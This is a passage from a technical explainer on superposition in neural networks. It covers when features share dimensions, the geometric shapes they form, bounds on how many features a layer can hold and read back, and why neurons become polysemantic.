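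The width at which full representation begins follows from comparing two costs. Dropping a feature costs roughly its variance, however wide the layer is. Storing it exposes it to interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks as the layer gets wider. If E is the average number of active features per input, the two costs become comparable at a width proportional to

E log(n/E)

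as long as E is large but much smaller than n. With 10,000 features, doubling E from 50 to 100 raises this width by a factor of about 1.7. Below the critical width, extra dimensions reduce the loss only slowly. Well above it, doubling the width roughly halves the loss.

Real features are not equally frequent, so Guo and colleagues also let the frequencies decrease gradually from the most common feature to the rarest. The networks then tended to store the common features first and needed more width to store the rarest ones. Their loss was still lower than with equal frequencies, because common features took up more of the space and were subject to less interference.

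Rarity has two opposite effects. When all features become rarer, sharing dimensions adds less to the loss, so the network can store more features. But a feature that becomes rarer than the rest contributes less to the loss and is more likely to be dropped. Elhage and colleagues saw the second effect in a network that stored five features as a pentagon, with p = 0.05 for each. When they made one feature about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed abruptly to two antipodal pairs that left out the rare feature.

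*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar critical width by a separate mathematical argument. The feature directions are fixed in advance, and each feature is either 0 or 1. The ReLU readout only has to identify which features are on, so the exact size of the reading doesn't matter. If the directions are spread evenly and overlap little, the readout succeeds with high probability for up to about m/log n randomly chosen active features, ignoring constant factors. This corresponds to a width of about E log n.

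Guo and colleagues point out that a network stops storing every feature at about the width where a simple readout could no longer tell which ones are active. The match is not exact, because the result on storage concerns the squared error of a trained network, while the result on readout concerns correct identification with given directions. The readout guarantee is also much weaker if it has to hold for every possible combination of active features, covering only about √m of them even for the most evenly spread directions.

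### What training actually reaches

All these calculations describe the best solution, but training has to find it by small steps from a random start. Elhage and colleagues followed the dimensionality of every feature during training in a network whose features all ended up in antipodal pairs. Features jumped between dimensionalities instead of drifting smoothly towards 1/2, and some swapped places, while the loss dropped suddenly. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger networks consist of many small jumps like these. McGrath's two minima suggest an explanation, in which the network stays near one minimum for a while and then moves to another.

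Chen and colleagues identified some of these stopping places in the network with six features and two dimensions, where one feature is active at a time. The slope of the loss is zero at these points, so training slows down nearby. In one common sequence, the network jumps from four stored features to five, then sets the bias of the missing sixth feature to that feature's average value, 1/12, which lowers the loss from 0.069 to 0.062. Chen and colleagues never saw training go on to store all six.

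The data do favour the last step, from five stored features to six. Chen and colleagues checked this with Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights based on how well it fits the data, rather than following a single path. With few examples, simpler arrangements are more probable because more of their weights can vary without affecting the loss. Storing the sixth feature fixes three more numbers, its bias and the two coordinates of its direction. Somewhere between 600 and 700 examples, the better fit outweighed this extra complexity, and most of the probability moved from five stored features to six. Chen and colleagues trained their networks on 1,000 examples, so a shortage of data did not prevent the step. They suggest that the two arrangements may be far apart or separated by a region of high loss, or that the step is possible but very unlikely.

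A network can also show superposition it doesn't need if training stops too early. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a test with 20 equally important features and 20 dimensions, where each feature should get its own dimension. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features appeared to share dimensions when S was 0.95, and 82% when S was 0.99. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension and the loss was close to zero. At S = 0.99, each feature is active in only one input in a hundred, so a short run provides few examples for learning to separate it from the others.

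## Which features end up sharing space?

We can know how much of a dimension each feature has without knowing which other features share it. The sharing matters for removing a concept, because erasing one feature's direction disturbs the features that overlap with it but not those at right angles to it. Elhage and colleagues started with the simplest case, in which all features are alike.

### Five common shapes

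Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions. The features in each network were independent, equally important and equally rare, and only their sparsity varied between networks. The squared lengths of the feature directions add up to roughly the number of stored features, since dropped features have a length near zero. Dividing 30 by that number gives the average share of a dimension per stored feature.

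As the features became rarer, this average did not fall smoothly. It stuck at 1 and then at 1/2, where it stayed over a wide range of sparsity. At 1/2 the features had formed antipodal pairs. The dimensionalities of individual features clustered at several other fractions too, and each fraction matched a shape with the tips of the feature directions as its corners:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature | Overlap between two features |
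|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | -1/3 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | -1/2 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | -1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 or -0.81 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | some positive, some negative |

A square antiprism looks like a cube with its top face turned 45 degrees. The features in each shape share its dimensions equally, so each feature's fraction is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features.

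Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves when they repel one another. The toy model poses a similar problem. Suppose that a network stores a fixed number of features at length 1 with no biases, and that only one feature is active at a time. Every stored feature then reads correctly when it is active, and the only error that depends on the arrangement is the interference, which is proportional to

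sum over i ≠ j of ReLU(W_i · W_j)²

This sum behaves like a repulsion energy. It grows as two directions get closer, and pairs at least 90 degrees apart add nothing to it. The best arrangement therefore spreads the directions out over the sphere.

The same formula suggests why antipodal pairs are so common. They fit 2m directions into m dimensions, the most possible without positive overlap. Pentagons and square antiprisms fit more than 2m directions, but this causes positive interference between some of them.

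Triangles and tetrahedra hold fewer features per dimension than pairs, but lose less information when several features are active together. If two features in a triangle are both fully active, each reads as 1/2, whereas both features in an antipodal pair would read as zero. A triangle loses everything only when all three features are equally active, because their directions then add up to zero. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can distinguish this input from an empty one.

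### Separate groups

For five electrons, the solution to the Thomson problem is a triangular bipyramid, with three points around the equator and one at each pole. For five features in three dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that three had a dimensionality of 2/3 and two had 1/2, rather than the 3/5 each would have if they shared the space equally.

A triangular bipyramid is a triangle and an antipodal pair that don't interfere with each other, because the three equatorial directions lie in a plane and the two poles lie on an axis at right angles to it. Together they use all three dimensions, since 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3. A pentagonal bipyramid splits in the same way into a pentagon and a pair, and an octahedron into three pairs.

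Elhage and colleagues suggest that this splitting lowers the loss because it limits how many features can interfere at once. It may also explain why three-dimensional shapes appear in a 30-dimensional layer, if the layer divides into independent pieces of one, two or three dimensions.

Ivanov and colleagues proved that if a network uses its full capacity of m dimensions, its features must fall into mutually orthogonal groups and be evenly spread within each group. Their 3,200 trained networks, each with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, used nearly all of their capacity.

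The proof uses an operation F that takes any direction v and adds up all the feature directions, each weighted by its overlap with v:

F v = sum over j of (W_j · v) W_j

In a network that uses the whole budget, every feature's dimensionality equals the upper limit from the previous section. A feature reaches that limit only when F turns W_i into a multiple of itself, λW_i. Two features with different values of λ must be at right angles, by a theorem of linear algebra. In the bipyramid, λ is 3/2 for the triangle and 2 for the pair, and each feature's dimensionality is 1/λ.

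The theorem doesn't limit the size of the groups, and a single group containing every feature would satisfy it. In practice, the condition holds only approximately. In the networks with the rarest features, the total fell slightly short of m, and a few features were spread over several groups.

### How much depends on the model

Elhage and colleagues wrote that some of this geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and thought it was probably at least partly peculiar to their model. Later work supports this. Shi and colleagues report that with the quadratic loss Scherlis and colleagues studied, the features sometimes form one large group where the ReLU model would form several small shapes. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced the 400-feature result but found that the phase diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions.

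The regular shapes also depend on the features being equally frequent and important. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature in a pentagon more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer, until the pentagon changed into the antipodal pairs described earlier. Features in real data differ in frequency and importance, so perfect pentagons are unlikely in a language model even if the same pressures apply there.

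### Who becomes whose neighbour

When features are independent and identical, which ones overlap is random, because swapping any two leaves the loss unchanged. Correlations between features give some arrangements a lower loss than others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) measured how consistent the arrangement is by training ten small classifiers in each of several settings and comparing the angles between the same classes across runs. With six classes in two dimensions, the angles in different runs had an average correlation of 0.18 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.47 for inputs correlated in pairs and 0.92 for inputs with global correlations. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the figures were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80.

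To find out which arrangements correlations produce, Elhage and colleagues built two kinds of feature sets. The features in a correlated set are always active together, although their strengths vary independently. An image classifier might have such a set for animals, with features for fur, ears and eyes. In an anticorrelated set, only one feature can be active at a time. The trained networks arranged them as follows:

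| Features | Dimensions | Arrangement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Two correlated pairs | 2 | Partners at right angles |
| Two anticorrelated pairs | 2 | Partners in opposite directions |
| Three correlated pairs | 2 | A hexagon, with partners side by side |
| Two correlated sets of ten | 10 | Features in the same set nearly at right angles |

Features that occur together end up at right angles if there is room, and side by side if there isn't. With even less room, they merge into a single direction. Features that never occur together end up opposite each other when they have to share space.

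A small calculation shows why. Take the previous section's example of two equally important features in one dimension, and change how often they occur together. Without biases, the average total squared error is:

| How the features occur | Stored in opposite directions | Merged, with both weights 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0 | p/3 |
| Independently | p²/3 | p/3 - p²/4 |
| Always together | p/3 | p/12 |

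Storing two features in opposite directions causes no error if they never occur together. If they always occur together, each distorts every reading of the other. Giving them the same direction then cuts the error to a quarter, because the average of the two values is often close to both. If there is space for a second dimension, putting the features at right angles is best because it removes the error.

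Merging also depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on three pairs of correlated features in two dimensions and varied the probability that a pair was active. At 0.05 or below, all six features stayed separate. Between about 0.05 and 0.15 one pair merged, between 0.15 and 0.2 two pairs did, and between 0.25 and 0.5 all three did. Above 0.5, the solution looked like principal component analysis. Pairs that are active less often interfere less with one another, so the network can more easily keep the two features in each pair separate.

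Merging is the worst case for removing feature A while keeping feature B, because the layer holds only their sum and has no separate trace of A to remove. In an antipodal pair, the feature most exposed to damage is one that rarely occurs with the feature being removed. The two may have unrelated subjects, so a tester who checks only related topics could miss the damage.

In the network with two sets of ten correlated features, the layer as a whole was in superposition, but the features within each set hardly interfered with one another. Elhage and colleagues suggest that if language models behave like this, researchers could study a narrow range of inputs almost as if there were no superposition, using standard tools such as principal component analysis.

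### A larger test of opposite pairs

The 2022 networks were few and small, so it was unclear how reliably features that seldom occur together end up opposite each other. Samanta and colleagues mainly study what happens when someone tries to erase one feature of such a pair, but they also ran a sweep of 1,200 small networks. They tracked two features, A and B, across six levels of sparsity, four layer widths and five levels of co-occurrence, with ten runs for each combination.

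To make A and B occur together less often, Samanta and colleagues first drew all the features independently. Whenever A and B were both present, a "gate" removed one of them at random with probability g. They counted A and B as an antipodal pair if the cosine of the angle between their directions was below -0.9 (an angle of more than about 154 degrees).

| g | Runs with A and B as an antipodal pair | Share |
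|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 of 240 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 61 of 240 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 76 of 240 | 32% |
| 0.75 | 89 of 240 | 37% |
| 1 | 116 of 240 | 48% |

The trend is strong, and it holds among only the runs whose loss had levelled off (13 of 191 at g = 0 and 113 of 201 at g = 1). But even when A and B never occurred together, they did not form a pair in about half the runs.

The gate also makes A and B rarer, as Samanta and colleagues acknowledge. Each is present with probability p - gp²/2 instead of p, so the sweep doesn't isolate the effect of co-occurrence. At g = 1, the gate lowers their frequency by only 2.5% when p is 0.05, but by 25% when p is 0.5. A cleaner test would hold the frequencies fixed.

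### When related features help one another

In all these experiments, the network has to avoid or filter out interference. But interference helped the Wikipedia networks of Prieto and colleagues, mentioned earlier, because words in ordinary text are correlated. They took the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the" and "of", and treated each word as a feature that is either present or absent in a passage. They then trained the usual ReLU network to compress and reconstruct the list of words present in each passage.

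With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The science words had their own region, with smaller clusters for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they usually appear with. No two month directions were at right angles, yet a linear readout recovered the months with an R² of 0.98.

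The months form a circle because of how they appear in text. January appears more often with February and December than with August, so a few shared patterns capture much of the variation among the months. If the months followed a perfect circular pattern that needed only two dimensions, each month's direction in a linear network would have a squared length of 1/6. One sixth of a month's reading would then come from that month, and the rest would come from the other months.

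This arrangement also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of the twelve directions would add up to 2, compared with 12 if each had length 1. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights that is common in language models, therefore favours this arrangement. In the Wikipedia networks, the clusters faded as the layer grew from 200 to 800 dimensions, but came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

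When "Christmas" is the only word in the input, its reading is only about 0.2, but words such as "December" and "Day" bring it closer to 1. The interference made the reading more accurate in 81% of the test passages that contained "Christmas". The ReLU is still needed, along with a negative bias, to prevent a false reading when "December" appears without "Christmas".

The network can infer rarer words almost entirely from the words around them. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had an R² above 0.5 in real passages but close to zero when each appeared alone. Removing such a word would be difficult because erasing its direction would weaken the readings of related words, and those words would still provide evidence for it.

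Prieto and colleagues reconciled these results with the earlier ones by varying the number of dimensions. They made artificial data with twelve features correlated in a circle, like the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it used antipodal pairs, and with twelve, each feature had its own dimension.

Features in the same network can also be at different stages. As the Wikipedia networks grew wider, the months moved to nearly right angles while the Roman numerals remained in an ordered pattern. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. Prieto and colleagues don't yet have a full mathematical account of when each arrangement occurs.

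But a circle doesn't always mean that features share space. Networks trained to add numbers on a clock face also arrange the numbers in a circle, even when no two numbers are correlated in the data, because they calculate with the sine and cosine of an angle. Prieto and colleagues call these value-coding features, since they represent a quantity rather than the presence of a concept. Similarly, *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) found a curve for the release years of songs, films and books in the language model Llama 2-7b. Moving the activations along the curve changed the years the model gave.

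Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two reasons for sharing. Marine biology and abstract algebra might share dimensions only because they rarely appear together, which they call incidental interference. The days of the week might share dimensions because their order matters, which they call structural interference. Removing one concept could damage unrelated knowledge in the incidental case and closely related knowledge in the structural case, so a retain set needs to cover both.

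## How many features fit, and what does it take to read them back?

Estimates of how many features a layer can hold vary widely, largely because they count different things. Some count nearly perpendicular directions, some count messages the layer can distinguish, and others count features a readout can recover at the same time.

### Directions, messages and readable features

In *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, Luisto (2025) calls two directions almost orthogonal if the cosine of the angle between them is between -ε and ε. With ε = 0.1, the angle can be from about 84 to 96 degrees.

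An easy way to find such directions is to choose them at random. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, set each of the m coordinates to 1/√m or -1/√m at random. The chance that a given pair overlaps by more than ε is at most 2 exp(-mε²/2). A set of n directions has about n²/2 pairs, so a suitable set exists if n is below exp(mε²/4), which grows exponentially with m. At ε = 0.1, this guarantees about 28,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions and about 22 trillion in 12,288, the width of GPT-3. In 768 dimensions, it guarantees only six, although 768 directions can be exactly orthogonal. Luisto warns that standard estimates of this kind tend to be poor below several thousand dimensions.

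A large number of directions doesn't guarantee that a network can read the features back, because many small overlaps can add up.

If a layer's values are precise enough, very few dimensions can also distinguish a huge number of inputs. Suppose x_1 and x_2 are each 0 or 1, and one dimension stores h = x_1 + 2x_2. The four possible inputs give h = 0, 1, 2 and 3, so h determines both features. Adding 4x_3, 8x_4 and so on would store any number of features, but each new feature doubles the number of values to distinguish.

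Shi and colleagues give the limit for finite precision. If each coordinate lies between -R and R, and two values must differ by at least d to count as different, m coordinates can represent at most (1 + 2R/d)^m different messages. Specifying which 50 of 10,000 features are active takes about 450 bits. With 256 distinguishable values per coordinate, 57 coordinates could in principle hold that much. But an error in one coordinate could then completely change which features are read back. Vompa (2026) adds in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that such codes are very hard to learn by gradually adjusting the weights.

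Later layers need to recover features while others are active. The number they can recover depends on the readout and on k, the number of features active at once.

### The least possible overlap

When n is larger than m and all the directions have length 1, the total squared overlap has a minimum:

sum over i ≠ j of (W_i · W_j)² ≥ n(n - m)/m

To derive this, write W_ai for coordinate a of feature i's direction. For any two neurons a and b, let T_ab be the sum of W_ai W_bi over all features. Multiplying out the squares shows that

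sum over all i and j of (W_i · W_j)² = sum over all a and b of T_ab²

The right-hand side is at least the sum of the m squares T_aa². The m numbers T_aa add up to n, because their sum is the total of the squared coordinates of n directions of length 1. For a fixed total, the sum of squares is smallest when the numbers are equal, so it is at least m(n/m)² = n²/m. Subtracting the n cases where i = j, which contribute 1 each, leaves at least n(n - m)/m for the pairs with i ≠ j.

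For five features in two dimensions, the minimum total squared overlap is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. A regular pentagon reaches this minimum. Each direction has an overlap of 0.31 with two others and -0.81 with the remaining two, so the squared overlaps add up to 1.5 per feature, or 7.5 in total. Negative overlaps, which a ReLU can filter out, account for 6.5 of the 7.5.

Dividing the minimum by the n(n - 1) ordered pairs gives an average, and the worst pair must be at least as bad. Some pair therefore has an overlap of at least

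√( (n - m) / (m(n - 1)) )

in size. This is the Welch bound. It is 0.5 for three directions in a plane, which a triangle achieves. For five it is 0.61, while the pentagon's worst overlap is 0.81. Only sets whose overlaps all have the same size can meet the bound.

When n is much larger than m, the Welch bound is close to 1/√m, or 0.036 in 768 dimensions. A tolerance of ε = 0.01 is below this, so 768 dimensions can hold at most 831 almost orthogonal directions. The number of directions can grow exponentially only when the tolerance is well above 1/√m.

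These bounds also limit linear readouts. Shi and colleagues show that if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, reading each one along its own direction gives a total squared error of at least n(n - m)/m times the variance. The lowest error any linear readout can reach is n - m times the variance. For the pentagon, these limits are 7.5 and 3 times the variance. The better readout multiplies every reading by 2/5, which shrinks the false signals but also understates the real ones.

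### Linear readouts and sparse optimisation

A feature is linearly accessible if a fixed weighted sum of the activations h recovers it. Garg and colleagues point out that storing features as directions doesn't guarantee this. They studied a strict version, in which the same readout directions V_i must work for every input with at most k active features. If the features take values between -1 and 1, each reading V_i · h must be within ε of the feature's true value.

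A width of order k² log n is enough if ε is treated as a constant. At that width, random directions can have all their overlaps below ε/k, so each reading picks up at most k false signals, which add up to less than ε. The k is squared because the required width grows with the inverse square of the allowed overlap.

Garg and colleagues also proved that a width of order (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary when the error limit ε is below 1/2 and k grows no faster than log n. In a narrower layer, at least one readout direction overlaps by more than ε/k with the directions of 2k other features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so activating k such features together causes a reading error of more than ε.

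Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't avoid this requirement. If the output has to be positive exactly when a feature is on, the weighted sum before the ReLU must already be higher for every input with the feature than for any input without it. A linear readout with a threshold would therefore work just as well.

The readout directions don't have to match the feature directions. If "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.71, 0.71), the two overlap, but the readout directions (1, -1) for "cat" and (0, 1.41) for "happy" still recover both features exactly. A successful probe may therefore find a different direction from the one the network uses to store the feature.

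Sparse optimisation needs much less width. Among all lists x' that would produce the observed activations (Wx' = h), it finds the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. This recovers every input with up to k active features exactly if W roughly preserves the distances between sparse inputs. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, note that random directions very probably have this property at a width of order k log(n/k). But the method requires knowing W and solving a new optimisation problem for each input, and Elhage and colleagues point out that it is much more powerful than the single layer in their toy model.

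Like the ReLU readout of on/off features discussed earlier, a linear readout can manage with less width if it doesn't have to work for every combination. The k² requirement comes from the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. With random directions, positive and negative interference usually cancel in part, so the total is closer to √k times a typical overlap than to k times. Vompa proved that, without noise, a width of

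(2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

is enough to keep every error below ε with probability at least 1 - δ. This holds for any combination of active features chosen independently of the random directions. On average, then, a random set of directions fails for at most a fraction δ of the combinations.

The table compares the three guarantees. The example has a million features, ten of them active, an error limit of 0.5 and a 1% chance that the random directions fail.

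| Readout | What it has to recover | Sufficient width | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Every combination of up to k features, within ε | Order of k² log n | 25,800 |
| One linear map | A combination chosen independently of the random directions, within ε | Order of k log n | 1,530 |
| Sparse optimisation | Every combination of up to k features, exactly | Order of k log(n/k) | 115 times a constant |

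Trained networks don't have random directions, and correlated features can help reconstruct one another, as "December" does for "Christmas". But Vompa points out that reasoning may depend on unusual combinations that lack the usual context, such as Christmas in July. The average case may therefore overstate how well features can be reconstructed.

If k stays fixed, all three widths grow only logarithmically with n, so the number of features can grow exponentially with width. But if each feature is active with a fixed probability p, adding features also increases k. Elhage and colleagues calculated that the required width is then at least of order np log(1/p), so n can grow only in proportion to the width m. This limit is higher when features are rarer, and reducing p from 1% to 0.1% raises it by a factor of about 6.7.

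### When no readout can work

Sometimes the activations don't contain enough information for any readout to recover the features. In the triangle from the previous section, the three directions add up to zero, so raising all three features by the same amount, for example from 0 to 1, leaves h unchanged.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours, using the three directions to represent red, green and blue. Dark red (1/3, 0, 0) has the same h as salmon pink (1, 2/3, 2/3). Two inputs collide when they produce the same activations, and no readout can then tell them apart.

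A linear layer with more features than dimensions always maps some pairs of inputs to the same h, but these collisions matter only if both inputs in a pair can occur. If at most two of the three colours are ever present, no two possible inputs collide in the triangle. A readout can then recover the values exactly by measuring h along each direction, multiplying the results by 2/3 and subtracting the smallest from all three. For the input (1, 1, 0), the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and -1. Multiplying gives 0.33, 0.33 and -0.67, and subtracting -0.67 gives 1, 1 and 0. The usual ReLU readout would give 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

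Because of this difference, a failed linear probe is not enough to show that a method has removed a concept. In the earlier example, h = x_1 + 2x_2, a linear probe can explain only a fifth of the variance in x_1 if the two features are independent and equally frequent. h is 1 or 3 when x_1 is on and 0 or 2 when it is off, so no threshold on h separates these cases. But x_1 is on exactly when h is odd, so a nonlinear probe could recover it perfectly.

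A collision limits what anyone can recover from those activations. If every input with a concept produces the same activations as an otherwise identical input without it, the layer has no separate trace of the concept, and anyone reading it can only guess from other features that tend to accompany the concept. A few isolated collisions are much weaker evidence that the layer lacks the concept, since each feature in the triangle is easy to read when it is active alone. Another layer may still hold the information.

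Comparing raw activations can also mislead. Liu and colleagues simulated pairs of networks that had identical features but stored them along independent random directions. When m was much smaller than n, two common similarity scores were only about m/n. Some pairs that shared fewer features scored higher than pairs that had identical features but were more compressed. When they trained networks to compress and reconstruct the features, the decoders recovered them almost perfectly until the layer became too narrow for sparse recovery. Activations could therefore change a lot after unlearning because the features moved, even if none were lost.

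### How close trained networks come to the limits

In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) measured how close the interference in real sets of directions comes to the theoretical minimum. For each set, they took the best linear readout, scaled so that a feature active alone at strength 1 reads as 1, and divided its average squared interference by that minimum, (n - m)/(m(n - 1)).

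Random directions had ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005, so a ratio near 1 doesn't show that training has found an efficient arrangement. Borobia and colleagues also measured 40 released sets of directions, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the weights of a language model. All 40 had more interference than the same number of random directions of the same width, with ratios from 1.0055 to 1.2018.

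The excess comes from some features being easier to recover than others. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, their R² scores under the best linear readout add up to m. The ratio is 1 only when every feature has the same score, m/n. In the released sets, some features have much lower scores than others, so they would be harder to find with a linear probe.

This unevenness seems to reflect what the models learned. Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of the small language model SmolLM2-135M had ratios of only 1.0038 to 1.0065. Autoencoders trained the same way on the real model had higher ratios in all ten layers tested. Borobia and colleagues compared only one such pair of models, so the result may not hold for others.

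Minimizing the total squared overlap between features doesn't guarantee that they can be read back. Four features stored as two antipodal pairs at right angles have a total squared overlap of 4, the minimum for four features in two dimensions. The total is also 4 if two features share the direction (1, 0) and the other two share (0, 1). A ReLU can recover any feature in the antipodal arrangement when only that feature is active, but no readout can distinguish two features that share a direction.

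Borobia and colleagues therefore also measured how many on/off features can be active before a linear readout with a threshold fails to detect a feature in at least one combination. They trained small networks on one synthetic task, mostly with twice as many features as dimensions. Networks trained on the usual squared error failed once two features were active, because some feature directions were very short. Networks trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, handled about four active features with 50 dimensions and ten with 400. Random directions handled about three and eight, respectively.

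These are worst cases, and a readout may handle many more features on typical inputs. The measured limit for random directions grew roughly with the square root of the width, as the k² requirement suggests. It grew more slowly for the trained networks, whose advantage over random directions fell from 42% at 50 dimensions to 18% at 400.

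## Why do single neurons respond to several features, and can a network compute that way?

The networks in the previous sections have no meaningful neurons because their middle layer has no activation function. Rotating all the feature directions together therefore leaves every overlap and output unchanged. To study polysemantic neurons, Elhage and colleagues needed a model with a privileged basis, in which individual neurons are special directions.

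### Ten features and five neurons

They made one by applying a ReLU to the middle layer:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x' = ReLU(W^T h + b)

Each column of W now shows which neurons a feature turns on, and each row shows which features a neuron responds to. Elhage and colleagues trained this model with ten features and five neurons, making each feature 25% less important than the one before. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss. As before, p is the probability that a feature is active.

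| p | Features stored | How the neurons hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | Each feature has its own neuron |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 6 | Three features have their own neurons; three share the other two |
| 0.15 | 7 | Two features have their own neurons; five share the other three |
| 0.12 | 7 | One feature has its own neuron; six share the other four |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 8 | All five neurons are shared |
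| 0.04 or less | 10 | Each feature has its own pair of neurons |

Most of the shared neurons follow a simple code. When three features share two neurons, one feature turns on both neurons and the other two turn on one each. When six features share four neurons, one neuron seems to separate the three more important features from the three less important ones. Of the remaining three neurons, each more important feature uses two and each less important feature uses one. In the last row, every feature turns on a different pair of the five neurons, which form exactly ten pairs. Elhage and colleagues found no simple explanation for the code at p = 0.15.

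Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the model has a serious weakness. The network only has to copy its input, and the ReLU in the middle layer doesn't help with copying. If the middle layer has biases, training makes them positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where a ReLU changes nothing. Without biases, a network with enough features imitates a bias by averaging over many of them. The researchers chose such a small network partly to avoid this problem.

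### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage of room

The neurons in those networks are polysemantic because ten features don't fit into five neurons. But a neuron can also respond to several features when no feature directions overlap, as with the "French" and "dog" directions after the 45-degree turn.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives an example in which it is useful for neurons to respond to several features. The product xy equals (x + y)²/4 - (x - y)²/4, and a layer of ReLU neurons can approximate each square with short straight pieces. Each neuron's input is either x + y or x - y. A researcher who varied x and y separately would find neurons that respond to both, although the layer has only two features to represent. One could reply that x + y and x - y are the natural features here. According to the post, cases like this also probably don't explain the neurons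 in language models that respond to unrelated things.

Sparse features drift off the neuron axes more easily. Aligning with the axes helps mainly on inputs where several features are active, and such inputs are rare when features are sparse. Other influences on training, such as random variation between batches of data, can then outweigh the benefit of alignment.

Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, describe another cause, which they call incidental polysemanticity. They trained networks to copy inputs with one active feature at a time. Each network had at least as many neurons as features, so every feature could have had its own neuron. A penalty on the total size of the activations encouraged each feature to use few neurons.

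Training starts from random weights, so each feature begins with a slightly larger weight on one neuron than on the others. Learning to reconstruct the feature makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks every weight by the same fixed amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero, until only one neuron represents the feature, usually the one that started with the largest weight.

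Sometimes two features start with large weights on the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, each feature causes a false reading of the other, and the neuron ends up representing only the feature with the larger weight. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output removes the false readings, so the loss doesn't push the features onto separate neurons. They keep sharing the neuron as an antipodal pair, even though other neurons are free.

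The number of such accidents is easy to estimate. Two given features start on the same neuron with probability 1/m, and their signs are opposite half the time. With about n²/2 pairs of features, the network should end up with roughly

n²/(4m)

polysemantic neurons. For 256 features this gives 64 when there are 256 neurons, and 4 when there are 4,096. Trained networks in this range followed the formula closely. To bring the expected number down to one, a network would need about 16,000 neurons for its 256 features.

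Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity, so the penalty isn't essential. The restriction to one active feature at a time probably matters more. If two features on the same neuron were sometimes active together, they would interfere with each other and training would tend to separate them, though only weakly if this happened rarely.

### Telling the causes apart

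If the features are only rotated off the neuron axes, one rotation of the activations will put each feature on its own axis. No rotation can do this if the features' directions overlap, whether by accident or because the layer has too few dimensions. To tell these two causes apart, Shi and colleagues suggest also counting how many features a decoder can recover. If it recovers more than m, the layer holds more features than it has dimensions.

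Training wider copies of the network would also help distinguish the two causes. Sharing caused by a lack of room should disappear once there is a neuron for every feature, if training runs long enough, while accidental sharing should decrease only gradually, in proportion to 1/m. Retraining at the same width is less informative, because uncorrelated features get different partners from run to run in either case.

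All these tests require a list of the features, which nobody has for a language model. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

It can be unclear whether a neuron is polysemantic at all. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021, cited by Shi and colleagues) looked at the inputs that most strongly activate random directions and found coherent patterns about as often as for real neurons. Words with several senses cause another problem, because a neuron that seems to respond to both rivers and money may just respond to the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard polysemanticity scores to inputs containing such words. In about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated a flagged neuron, the two inputs shared a word form and did not involve different concepts.

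### Computing absolute values

So far the networks have only had to store features and read them back. A real layer also computes new features from old ones, and the neurons' activation functions do much of that work. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a network on a task that needs the ReLU in the middle layer, which is to output the absolute value of every feature. The features can now be negative, with active values spread evenly between -1 and 1, and the network learns separate weights for reading and writing:

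h = ReLU(W_1 x)

y' = ReLU(W_2 h + b)

Two neurons can compute one absolute value exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x). A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution. Elhage and colleagues gave 100 features of decreasing importance to a network with 40 neurons, which could handle only 20 features if none of them shared neurons.

At p = 0.3 and above, every neuron responded to a single feature. A few slightly polysemantic neurons appeared at p = 0.1. At 0.03, a small group of highly polysemantic neurons handled the less important features, and by 0.001 all 40 neurons were highly polysemantic. The network can therefore compute with shared neurons as well as store features in them, although its outputs are approximate.

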